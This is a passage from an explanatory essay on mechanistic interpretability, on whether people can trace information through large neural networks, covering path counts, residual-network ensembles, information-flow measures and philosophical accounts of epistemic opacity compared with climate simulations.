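# Can people follow information through large neural networks?

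## What it means to follow information through a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers write the general form of that arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks whose inputs and outputs stand for text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the computation inside trained networks to work out how they arrive at their outputs. People disagree about whether anyone can follow that computation in a network of realistic size, and the answer depends a good deal on what "follow" means.

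A network's developers can print every number that training produced and record what each internal component does on any input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers do not explain the model or let anyone predict its response to a new prompt. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likewise notes that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly, and change any number in it at will. Few natural scientists have such access to what they study, yet the developers of a language model often cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

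The gap comes from training. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. When a language model names the capital of Texas, it isn't following a rule that a programmer wrote. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to make the next word of the training text slightly more likely. Whatever procedure the model learns for naming capitals is somewhere in those numbers, unlabeled.

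### Neurons, weights and layers

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron, a short calculation that only loosely resembles a brain cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron with two inputs might have weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.5. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the sum is −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0. This output, called the neuron's activation, depends on the input, whereas the weights are learned numbers that stay fixed once training ends.

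You can't tell how much one unit affects another from the weight alone, because the effect also depends on the other inputs at the time. In the same toy neuron, when the inputs are 3 and 2, raising the first to 3.5 doesn't change the output, because the sum is still below zero. When the inputs are 3 and 1, the same change raises the output by 0.25.

Networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. A network can therefore be treated as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the direct connections between them as edges. A path is any chain of edges from an input to an output, and even modest networks have far too many paths for anyone to list.

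### How a transformer produces one word

Most language models today are transformers, a design that adds some structure to this picture. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin".

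A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The prompt here has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one each. For each token, the network looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result, so later layers receive the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

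Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. At every position a head uses fixed weights to compute three short lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position against the key at each position up to and including that one, which yields a score for each. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The head then blends the values in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the blend to the current position's stream. (Researchers often call these fractions "attention weights", which is confusing, since the network computes them afresh for every prompt. In the vocabulary above they are activations.)

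The other component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of ordinary neurons and works within one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" into the position where "Bridge" stands, and an MLP can then combine the two into something that represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

This design lets us work out part of how information moves through the Dallas prompt without looking at the weights. The network produces its answer at the last token, "is", which comes right after "Dallas". MLPs don't move information between positions, so anything about Dallas that affects the answer must have passed through at least one attention head. Attention heads can't read from later positions, so "is" cannot have influenced what the network computed at "Dallas".

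After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more set of weights. This gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so each run, or forward pass, yields one new token. An explanation of "Austin" therefore covers only one forward pass. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits (subsets of nodes and edges that researchers claim carry out a particular behaviour) work on one token at a time, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise.

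The running sum is the feature of transformers that helps researchers most. At the final position,

*residual stream = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added*

leaving aside some rescaling between layers, which on any one input comes close to multiplying the stream by a single number. It is tempting to read the causes of "Austin" straight off this sum, by asking how far each term pushed up the logit for "Austin". The difficulty is that the terms are not independent. A head in the twentieth layer computed its contribution from a stream that nineteen earlier layers had already altered, and it might have added something quite different had one of them behaved differently.

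### Three senses of "following"

People who disagree about whether anyone can follow a large network are often talking about separate things.

One way to follow information through a network is to carry out its arithmetic. A computer does this without error every time it runs the network. A person could do it in principle, but it would take too long to be useful. A network performs roughly one multiplication per weight at each token position, so for a small model with a billion weights, a person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need about 32 years per position. They would also learn little by finishing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the physical implementation of a computation from the algorithm it carries out and from the goal that the algorithm serves. The arithmetic is the implementation, and there is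 essentially nothing left to find out about it.

Following information can also mean identifying which internal parts caused an output. This takes experiments, because running the network does not by itself reveal the causes. In a technique called patching, a researcher replaces an activation with one recorded on a different prompt, then runs the rest of the network to see whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the activity they had identified with Texas and switched on activity they had identified with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is fairly direct evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the state to reach its answer.

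Computers can do much of this work. Once someone has specified what to change and what to measure, a program can repeat the experiment on thousands of components and rank them by effect. People still choose the comparison, and they usually judge what the parts stand for. The results can mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a network stored a concept in one place, yet could alter the network's knowledge of it by editing a different place. In other cases, researchers switched off a component and the remaining ones took over its function, which made the component look less important than it was.

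In the most demanding sense, following information through a network means having a short account that predicts what the network will do on new inputs. For the Dallas prompt, such an account might be that the network works out which state the city is in, then produces that state's capital. This implies that replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should give "Sacramento", and that changing the internal representation of the state should change the answer even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. If the network had simply memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", it would still answer the original prompt correctly, but the internal change should not affect its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that both routes operate side by side, so the one-sentence account is useful but incomplete.

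Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this kind of account to compression. Someone understands a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce those observations or predict new ones. The description also has to use concepts that its reader can work with, because a zip file is shorter than the original but nobody understands it any better. How precise the description must be depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system would need a much more precise one.

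Following a network in this sense requires a person. Another program might well write the account, but a person follows the network only if they can understand that account and make predictions with it. Suitable accounts may not exist. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may compute with concepts for which people have no words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to handle unfamiliar inputs, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so the case for it has to come from examples.

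### Two senses of "information flow"

The word "information" is also ambiguous. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020), a theoretical paper written mainly for neuroscientists, distinguishes two common uses. Sometimes "information flows from A to B" means that A influences B, whatever the content. At other times it means that what A sends to B contains something about a specific variable, which the paper calls the message. The paper develops the second idea with a purely statistical measure, which can be calculated from recordings of the system without disturbing it.

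The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. The obvious test, which counts an edge as carrying information about a message M whenever the mutual information between M and the edge's signal is above zero, can miss information that edges carry only jointly. For example, let M and Z be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. One edge carries Z, and another carries 1 if M and Z differ and 0 if they match. Each signal alone is a fair coin flip whatever M is, so its mutual information with M is zero. Yet a node that receives both signals can recover M exactly, so by this test M would have vanished from the network and then reappeared.

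Venkatesh and colleagues therefore count an edge as carrying information about M if its signal depends on M given the signals on some set of other edges at the same moment. In symbols, there must be a set S of other edges for which I(M; X | S) > 0, where X is the signal on the edge in question. Under this definition, both edges in the example carry the message, and Venkatesh and colleagues prove that the message can no longer disappear and return. Applying the definition requires a search through every possible set of edges, and a fully connected system of N nodes has 2^(N²) such sets. They concede that this could be prohibitive beyond five or six nodes, although real brain circuits are far from fully connected.

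Even this repaired definition does not always match cause and effect. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) give two cases in a follow-up on artificial networks, *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* The simpler case, adapted to the running example, is a neuron whose activation is 1 when the prompt names a Texan city and 0 otherwise, and whose outgoing weights are all zero. A researcher could train a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations) on this neuron and identify prompts that name Texan cities without error. But deleting the neuron would change nothing, since no later part of the network receives anything from it.

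In the opposite case, a node carries no information about the message by the statistical definition, yet it affects whether the message gets through. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds the message, which is 0 or 1, to an independent gate signal. When the gate is 0, the neuron outputs the message. When the gate is −2, the sum is always negative, so the neuron outputs 0. If the node that supplies the gate is deleted, the message gets through every time.

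The same follow-up paper has some evidence on how often the two senses diverge in practice. Venkatesh and colleagues trained small networks on biased data and measured how much information about a protected attribute, such as gender or race, each edge carried. Removing edges with larger flows reduced the bias in the output more, so the statistical measure helped identify where an intervention would work. But each edge's score included the size of its weight, so this was not quite a pure test of observation against intervention. An edge with a weight of zero would have scored zero, which rules out the dead-end neuron by construction.

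Brain researchers rely on statistics because they can often record from a brain when they cannot safely or precisely alter it. In an artificial network, researchers can change an activation with a line or two of code. Statistical dependence also exists only across a range of inputs, whereas a question such as "why Austin?" concerns a single input. From here on, "information flow" means causal contribution unless the text specifies the statistical kind. For the Dallas prompt, the flow along an edge is the change in the probability of "Austin" when a researcher alters what passes along that edge.

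## How many paths a network has, and how they are added up

In the simplest kind of network, every unit in one layer has an edge to every unit in the next. A path passes through one unit in each layer, so the number of paths is the product of the layer sizes. The number of weights grows much more slowly, because each weight joins only two units in neighbouring layers.

For example, a small network for recognising handwritten digits might have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), three hidden layers of 100 neurons between input and output, and ten outputs, one per digit. Leaving aside the constants that neurons add,

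*weights = 784 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 99,400*

*paths = 784 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 10 = 7.84 billion*

At one path a second, a person would need about 248 years to look at every path. A fourth hidden layer of 100 neurons would add only 10,000 weights but multiply the number of paths by 100.

The network has many more paths than weights because paths share weights. Each weight between the input and the first hidden layer lies on 100,000 paths, and each weight into an output lies on 7.84 million.

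### Networks that can skip layers

In a residual network, a design introduced for image recognition in 2015, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The residual stream in transformers works the same way. A path can go through each block or skip it, so a network with *n* blocks has 2^*n* paths, even if we treat every block as a single node. With 54 blocks, that is about 1.8 × 10^16 paths.

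Transformers offer more choices per layer. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. In each layer a path first meets the heads. It can go through any one of the 12 or skip them all, which makes 13 options. It then goes through the MLP or skips it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, and

*26^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^16*

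paths through the whole network. This treats the prompt as if it had a single token. Heads can also bring in information from any earlier position, and for a ten-token prompt the number of paths that end at the last position comes to about 1.9 × 10^22. A computer that examined a billion paths a second would need three years for the first figure and about 590,000 years for the second.

The count also depends on how finely we divide the network. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and if we treat every neuron as a separate node, there are roughly 10^55 paths for a single token.

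### Adding up the paths without listing them

GPT-2 small nevertheless runs in a fraction of a second on a laptop, and its output reflects all of these paths. A much smaller network shows how. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden layers with two units each, and one output:

*h1 = 2a + b*  and  *h2 = a − b*

*k1 = h1 + 3h2*  and  *k2 = −h1 + 2h2*

*y = k1 + k2*

The network has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. If the units apply no further function to their sums, each path contributes its input times the weights along it, and *y* is the sum of these contributions. The table gives them, along with two cases in which the *h* and *k* units apply a ReLU.

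| Path | Product of weights | a = 1, b = 2, no ReLU | a = 1, b = 2, ReLU | a = 2, b = 1, ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a → h1 → k1 → y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a → h1 → k2 → y | −2 | −2 | off | off |
| a → h2 → k1 → y | 3 | 3 | off | 6 |
| a → h2 → k2 → y | 2 | 2 | off | off |
| b → h1 → k1 → y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b → h1 → k2 → y | −1 | −2 | off | off |
| b → h2 → k1 → y | −3 | −6 | off | −3 |
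| b → h2 → k2 → y | −2 | −4 | off | off |
| Total (*y*) | | −5 | 4 | 8 |

If there is no ReLU, you can get −5 without the table. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, *h1* is 4 and *h2* is −1, so *k1* is 1, *k2* is −6 and *y* is −5. This calculation uses each edge once. The value 4 at *h1* already combines the paths from *a* and *b*, and no later step has to separate them. Matrix multiplication, which computers use to run each layer, combines paths this way for the whole layer at once.

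The same method works backwards. The effect of a unit on *y* is the sum, over its outgoing edges, of the edge's weight times the effect of the unit at the other end. *k1* and *k2* each have an effect of 1. The effect of *h1* is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and that of *h2* is 3 + 2 = 5. So *a* has an effect of 2 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, and *b* has an effect of 1 × 0 + (−1) × 5 = −5. This is backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how to adjust each weight. The method saves no work in the toy network, which has ten edges and only eight paths, but in the digit network it goes through 99,400 edges instead of 7.84 billion paths.

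Reading paths individually can be misleading. Four paths run through *h1*, and they contribute 2, −2, 2 and −2, so its total effect is zero. Someone who found only the first path would wrongly conclude that *h1* pushes the output up. Across the whole network, the contributions add up to −5, although their absolute values add up to 23.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, show that a program can compute more than the total in the same time. They start from a formula that the mathematician Bauer published in 1974, which also applies to networks with nonlinear units. In this formula, the gradient of an output with respect to an input (how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly) equals a sum over all paths, where each path contributes the product of the local gradients along its edges. Backpropagation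 computes this sum in time proportional to the number of edges. If the program keeps the largest product at each node instead of adding the products up, it finds the strongest single path in the same time. In the toy network without a ReLU, ignoring signs, the strongest path runs from *b* through *h2* and *k1* and has a contribution of size 6.

Another variation computes the entropy of the paths, which is low when a few paths carry most of the gradient and high when many share it. Before this, researchers had ranked paths by listing them. Du and colleagues describe two earlier studies. The first went through 40,000 paths in a two-layer language model. The second, a follow-up on BERT, a larger model that Google released in 2018, had to use an approximation that could miss the right paths. With the new method, Du and colleagues traced how BERT matches verbs to subjects, and found that most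 of the gradient through its last attention layer went through the keys at the subject's tokens. Because this finding is about gradients, it strictly covers only small changes to the input.

Finding the best set of units is harder than finding the single best path, because units interact. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) wanted to extract the group of neurons responsible for an image classifier's prediction. They treated this as choosing a subset of neurons, which is an NP-complete problem, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. They solved an easier approximate version with backpropagation. The selected group could still contain millions of neurons, so their software first displayed it as layers and groups of neurons. Researchers studying language models later faced much the same two problems, a hard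 search and a large result, and dealt with them partly by choosing different units.

### Active paths

A ReLU acts as a gate that passes on positive sums and outputs 0 otherwise. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 in the toy network, *h2* would be −1, so the ReLU sets it to 0. *k1* then receives only *h1* and becomes 4. *k2* would be −4, so it is also set to 0, and *y* is 4. The two paths that remain active both go through *h1*, so the whole output now depends on *h1*, which had no net effect without the ReLU.

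Swapping the inputs to *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 opens *h2* again, so four paths are active and *y* is 8.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, turn this into an exact formula for ReLU networks without added constants. A path is active if every gate along it is open, and

*output = sum over all paths of (input × 1 if the path is active, or 0 if not × product of weights)*

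The weights in this formula are the same for every input, but the set of active paths changes. To see how much the choice of paths matters, Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. One network in each pair set which gates were open, and the other used those gates but had its own weights. When they fixed the gates as they were late in training and trained new weights from scratch, the network did as well on unseen images as an ordinary ReLU network. Gates from early in training gave worse results. They conclude that almost everything these networks learn is in the gates.

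If that holds more widely, an account that lists only the active paths and their strengths leaves out much of what the network learned. It also has to explain why those paths were active. In the toy network, for example, the two active paths for *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 give *y* = 2*a* + *b*, which matches the output exactly. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the same rule predicts 8, but the network outputs 11 because *h2* is now active. Predicting the second output therefore requires knowing about *h2*, even though no active path ran through it for the first input.

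Language models aren't quite this simple. Their MLPs mostly replace the ReLU with smoother functions that weaken a signal by varying amounts, and their attention fractions vary with the prompt. For a single prompt, researchers can treat those fractions as given and write out the path expansion of a transformer that has only attention heads. Like the rule above, the result holds only for the input it was worked out on.

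### Short paths in residual networks

Most paths might also be too weak to matter. The best-known case for this is *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which argues that the 2^*n* paths of a residual network behave much like an ensemble. An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and it usually still works well when a few members are removed.

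They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks to sort small photographs into ten classes, then deleted blocks without retraining. Deleting a block removes half of all paths, leaving only those that use its skip connection. For almost every block, this made no noticeable difference. Deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution had a modest effect. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance, because the only route from input to output went through it.

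The error then rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped blocks around. Deleting ten blocks left 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original number. (The paper gives roughly a millionth, which seems to be a mistake.) This raised the error rate to around 20%, from about 6% for an intact network, so the network was only partly robust. Deleting 20 blocks did severe damage.

Paths also differ in length, meaning the number of blocks they go through. Only one path goes through all 54 blocks, and 54 paths go through exactly one. Path lengths follow the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 54 coin tosses, so most are close to 27, and over 95% are between 19 and 35. To find out which lengths mattered in training, Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length and measured the gradient that reached the input. This gradient shrank roughly exponentially with length. When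 they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, nearly all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

A simple calculation gives about the same result. If each block passes on a quarter of the gradient it receives and the skip connection passes on all of it, then the route through that block carries a fifth of the combined strength. The typical path length, weighted by strength, is therefore 54 ÷ 5, or about 11 blocks.

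As a check, they trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, so typical paths during training went through 11 or 12 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that is not statistically significant. So it seems networks of this kind can be trained without their long paths.

This is a large reduction, but 0.45% of 1.8 × 10^16 is still about 80 trillion paths, far too many for a person to examine. The calculation also multiplies the number of paths by their average gradient *size*, so it can't show how much paths of the same length cancel each other out. And the gradient during training may be a poor guide to which paths produce the answer on a given image.

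*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supported the ensemble view by replacing most of the depth with parallel blocks. A 14-layer version had an error rate of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of a 110-layer residual network with as many weights. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still useful.

### Objections to the ensemble view

The phrase "2^*n* paths" suggests that a residual network's output is a sum of 2^*n* separate pieces, and for nonlinear blocks this isn't literally true. With two blocks, the output is

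*y2 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0))*

To get four paths, you would have to split the last term into *f2(y0)* and *f2(f1(y0))*. If *f2* is a ReLU, *y0* is 3 and *f1(y0)* is −2, the term is 1, but the two pieces add up to 3.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, work out what replaces the simple sum. They multiply each block *F* by a scaling factor λ and expand the network as a series in λ, where *z* is the input to the first block:

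*output = z + λ × (sum over blocks of F_i(z)) + λ² × (sum over pairs of blocks of F′_j(z) F_i(z)) + …*

The first sum has one term per block. The second has one term per pair of blocks, which multiplies the earlier block's output by the derivative *F′* of the later block. This is a linear approximation to applying the later block to that output. Terms for three or more blocks involve higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn say that these are much harder to describe and interpret. The number of terms still grows as 2^*n*, which they give as a reason why very deep residual networks become unstable unless something limits the size of the signal. They say their formula confirms the ensemble view, but note that the analogy is inexact because the paths share weights. I think the formula is at least as useful as a warning about interpreting paths separately.

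Another objection concerns what the deletion experiments show. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argue that a block can keep working when deletions change its input because successive blocks refine the same features. The first block in a group makes a rough estimate and the others improve it, so deleting one gives the next a slightly worse version of its usual input. In a 50-layer network, they found that estimates in the first three of four groups were right on average from the start and became less variable with each block, as this account predicts. The fourth group fit the prediction less well.

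In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that early blocks tended to change the representation substantially, while later ones made small corrections that reduced the error. In two of the four designs they tested, deleting the first few blocks was catastrophic, which doesn't fit the view of a network as an ensemble of interchangeable members. It wasn't catastrophic in the other two, which included the 110-layer design.

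The disagreement matters for tracing because it affects how we interpret a harmless deletion. If the paths are independent, the deleted path contributed little. If the blocks refine a shared estimate, this may be another case of the remaining parts compensating for the loss.

### How concentrated are contributions in language models?

Researchers had some evidence of concentration in image networks. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) followed individual pixels through a 16-layer image classifier and found many pathways in the early layers but only one or a few in the deep ones. The largest pathways tended to cross the groups of neurons that mattered most for the classification. However, the method adds 1 to every weight as it traces a pathway, so a pathway that is large by this measure may not contribute much to the sum over paths.

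The evidence on large language models mostly compares layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, mainly on ten maths word problems. Apart from the last few, layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream, relative to its size, than layers in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers computed, but it affected the model's current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Late layers therefore seem to send most of their contribution straight to the output.

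This makes tracing easier. If the last 40 layers had no influence on one another, a path could go through at most one of them, which would leave 41 options for that half of the network instead of 2^40, or about a trillion. The layers do influence one another weakly, so the actual reduction is smaller. Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping late layers at earlier tokens hardly changed the predictions at later tokens, which suggests that most of the important movement of information between positions happens in the first half.

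Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia-410m, a small open model. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers made similar small changes. This held for 99.6% of tokens, and the rest were mostly the first tokens of documents. Deeper models made smaller changes per layer. Using around 200 data points from another family of models, they estimated that the depth-dependent part of the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers (the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3). They think the most likely explanation is that many similar layers average out one another's errors, much as Veit and colleagues proposed for image networks.

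If so, short paths may together carry most of the signal, though each carries little. Someone who traced the ten strongest could miss most of the computation, because it would be spread over dozens of layers doing similar jobs. A summary that groups those layers might still work.

It is easy to read too much into measurements like these. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) computes a number that is 1 if the residual stream has the same pattern of similarities between inputs at every layer, and equals the number of layers if those patterns are unrelated. For models with at least 7 billion weights and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30. These low values don't show that the models use only one or two layers, because the residual stream is a running sum. Even if all *L* layers added completely unrelated information, the measure would be 2*L*/(*L*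 + 1), which is always below 2.

Fifteen of the 16 models they tested fell below even this reference value, by 20% to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to layers making correlated additions, and say it doesn't show that depth goes unused. But Liu, Kangaslahti and their co-authors found little correlation between neighbouring layers' additions. The results may be compatible, because one team compared the directions of the additions for single tokens, while the other used a measure that ignores rotations and averaged over whole passages. Neither study measured individual paths, so it remains uncertain how concentrated the paths are in a large language model.

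### The count depends on the units

A large network has too many paths to list, but a short account of it may still exist. It could be easy to follow if a few paths carried most of each output, the same gates stayed open across similar inputs, and the units along those paths stood for something a person can recognise.

The toy network without a ReLU has eight paths, half of which cancel, leaving *y* = 5(*a* − *b*). Since *h2* already computes *a* − *b*, we can redraw the network with *h2* as its only intermediate unit. It then has two paths, which contribute 5 and −10 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The redrawn network gives the same output as the original for every input, and its intermediate unit is easy to interpret as the difference between *a* and *b*. We could also replace *h1* and *h2* with arbitrary mixtures of the two and adjust the later weights to compensate. That network would produce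 identical outputs too, but its units would have no clear meaning.

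## Networks compared with complex simulations

Long before language models became common, philosophers were arguing about programs that nobody can follow. Their standard example is the computer simulation, a program that calculates step by step how a system changes over time. Simulations are a useful comparison for networks because people choose a simulation's equations and variables but still can't follow how it produces its results.

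*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) uses the example of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. The model has separate atmosphere and ocean components, advances in steps of 30 simulated minutes, and links the two components once per simulated day. In one application, average sea level in the model rose by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists could read every equation in the model, but nobody could have predicted that figure just by reading them.

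### When is a process opaque?

In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called simulations "epistemically opaque" because people can't directly inspect and verify most of the steps between the initial state and the final one. In 2009 he gave two more general definitions, which San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, compares:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
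- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

Ordinary opacity can go away. For example, a program you haven't read may stop being opaque to you once you read it. Essential opacity stays, because it comes from limits on what a person can ever take in. Humphreys classed simulations as essentially opaque, since no group of people could in practice reproduce such fast and complex computations. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, and asks whether scientists can sometimes turn one process into a less opaque one.

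Whether a network is essentially opaque on these definitions depends on which elements are relevant, and Beisbart thinks Humphreys never made this clear. If the relevant elements of HadCM3 are the states of its climate at various dates, scientists can know them, because they appear in the output. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to. Networks raise the same problem, since it isn't clear that every multiplication used to produce a token matters.

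The philosophers Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when people can't check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow, and imagines a "super-scientist" named Susan who has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She has followed the arithmetic, but she may not grasp that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently.

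Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He has in mind average scientists who have built the method and just run it for the first time. Understanding, in his sense, includes being able to work out how a slightly different set-up would change the outcome, and which change of set-up would produce a different outcome. For HadCM3, this would mean working out how another treatment of clouds would affect the figure of 0.44 metres, or what would have to change for the figure to be 0.32. Scientists find both extremely hard, because they can't solve the model's equations with pen and paper.

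### What networks share with simulations, and what they lack

Someone could explain the 0.44 metres in terms of the electrical events in the computer, the computations it performed, or the modelled climate. Beisbart thinks people can realistically know only the climate explanation, which consists of the starting conditions, the equations for air and water, and some assurance that the program solves those equations accurately enough. This is enough to know why the outcome arose, but far from enough to understand it in his demanding sense.

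A trained network also runs on hardware and performs computations, but it has no ready-made third level. A number in HadCM3 might stand for the temperature of a patch of ocean because a scientist assigned it that meaning. In a language model, people assign meanings only to the input and output tokens, and nobody has a list of which activations stand for Texas or anything else. So even the kind of knowledge that Beisbart considers fairly easy to get about a simulation is hard to get about a network.

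The philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction in 2022, summarised in Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). "How-opacity" concerns how a network changes in response to its training data, and "what-opacity" concerns what it has learned. Boge claims that what-opacity doesn't reduce to how-opacity and that only deep networks have it. The developers of HadCM3 may not understand its results, but they do know what its variables represent. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* (2019), Boge and Grünke look at high-energy physics, where researchers use both networks and simulations. They associate a separate kind of opacity with each and treat both kinds as contingent, so it makes sense to ask how people might overcome them.

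Søgaard disputes the idea that a network is opaque because its internal units have no assigned meaning. He sees a unit that combines several inputs as no more mysterious than mass, which is the product of volume and density. To test the idea, he takes a small model that everyone considers transparent, such as a short decision tree, adds one property that networks have, and checks whether the model becomes hard to explain. He tries five properties: large size, continuous values, nonlinear functions, internal units with no assigned meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. He concludes that only size is enough to prevent an expert from explaining why the model gives a certain output. Training in batches is enough to obscure how the model got its parameters, but he treats that as a separate kind of opacity.

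The toy network with inputs *a* and *b* partly supports Søgaard. Nobody assigned a meaning to *h2*, but it is easy to see that it computes *a* − *b*. However, he adds each property to a small model, so he could miss one that matters only in large models. He replies that online random forests (collections of decision trees that learn from data as it arrives) can also be large, have unlabelled internal parts and learn in batches, yet people usually consider them transparent. This seems to conflict with his claim that size is enough to make a model opaque.

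The climate model, however, is much too large to survey, yet people can still explain its outcomes in terms of oceans and clouds because its variables have meanings. This suggests that although labels may be dispensable in a network with four internal units, people need them in a network with millions because they have no other explanation to use. This conclusion is close to what Facchini and Termine call the "received view" among researchers on explainable AI, which attributes opacity both to a network's complexity and to its not computing with symbols.

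Labels don't guarantee understanding either. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Beisbart points out that the states and the rule are very simple, yet people find it very difficult to understand how such simulations produce their outcomes.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in both simulations and machine learning doesn't come from the limits of the person studying the system and isn't affected by changes in those limits. If so, a more capable person would not always find the system easier to follow. Missing labels don't look like a clear case of this kind of opacity, though, since researchers can try to supply them.

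Networks are easier to study than simulations in one respect, because researchers can run experiments on them much faster. Scientists can answer many what-if questions about a climate model by changing something and running it again. Beisbart objects to the idea that this makes the model less opaque, because the runs take a lot of computing time and mostly teach scientists rough rules, such as that rainfall goes up when some other quantity does. He cites a measurement of about four hours of processor time per simulated month for a low-resolution version of HadCM3, which would come to 200 days for a century. A small language model completes a forward pass in a fraction of a second, so researchers can alter its activations thousands of times in an afternoon. Computing time is therefore a much weaker objection for networks. His other objection still applies, because researchers can have a thousand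 experimental results without knowing why they came out as they did.

### Length and width

A language model could be harder to follow than a climate simulation if it runs more steps in sequence. The table compares the number of sequential steps, counting each attention stage and each MLP stage of a transformer as one step.

| Process | Calculation | Sequential steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
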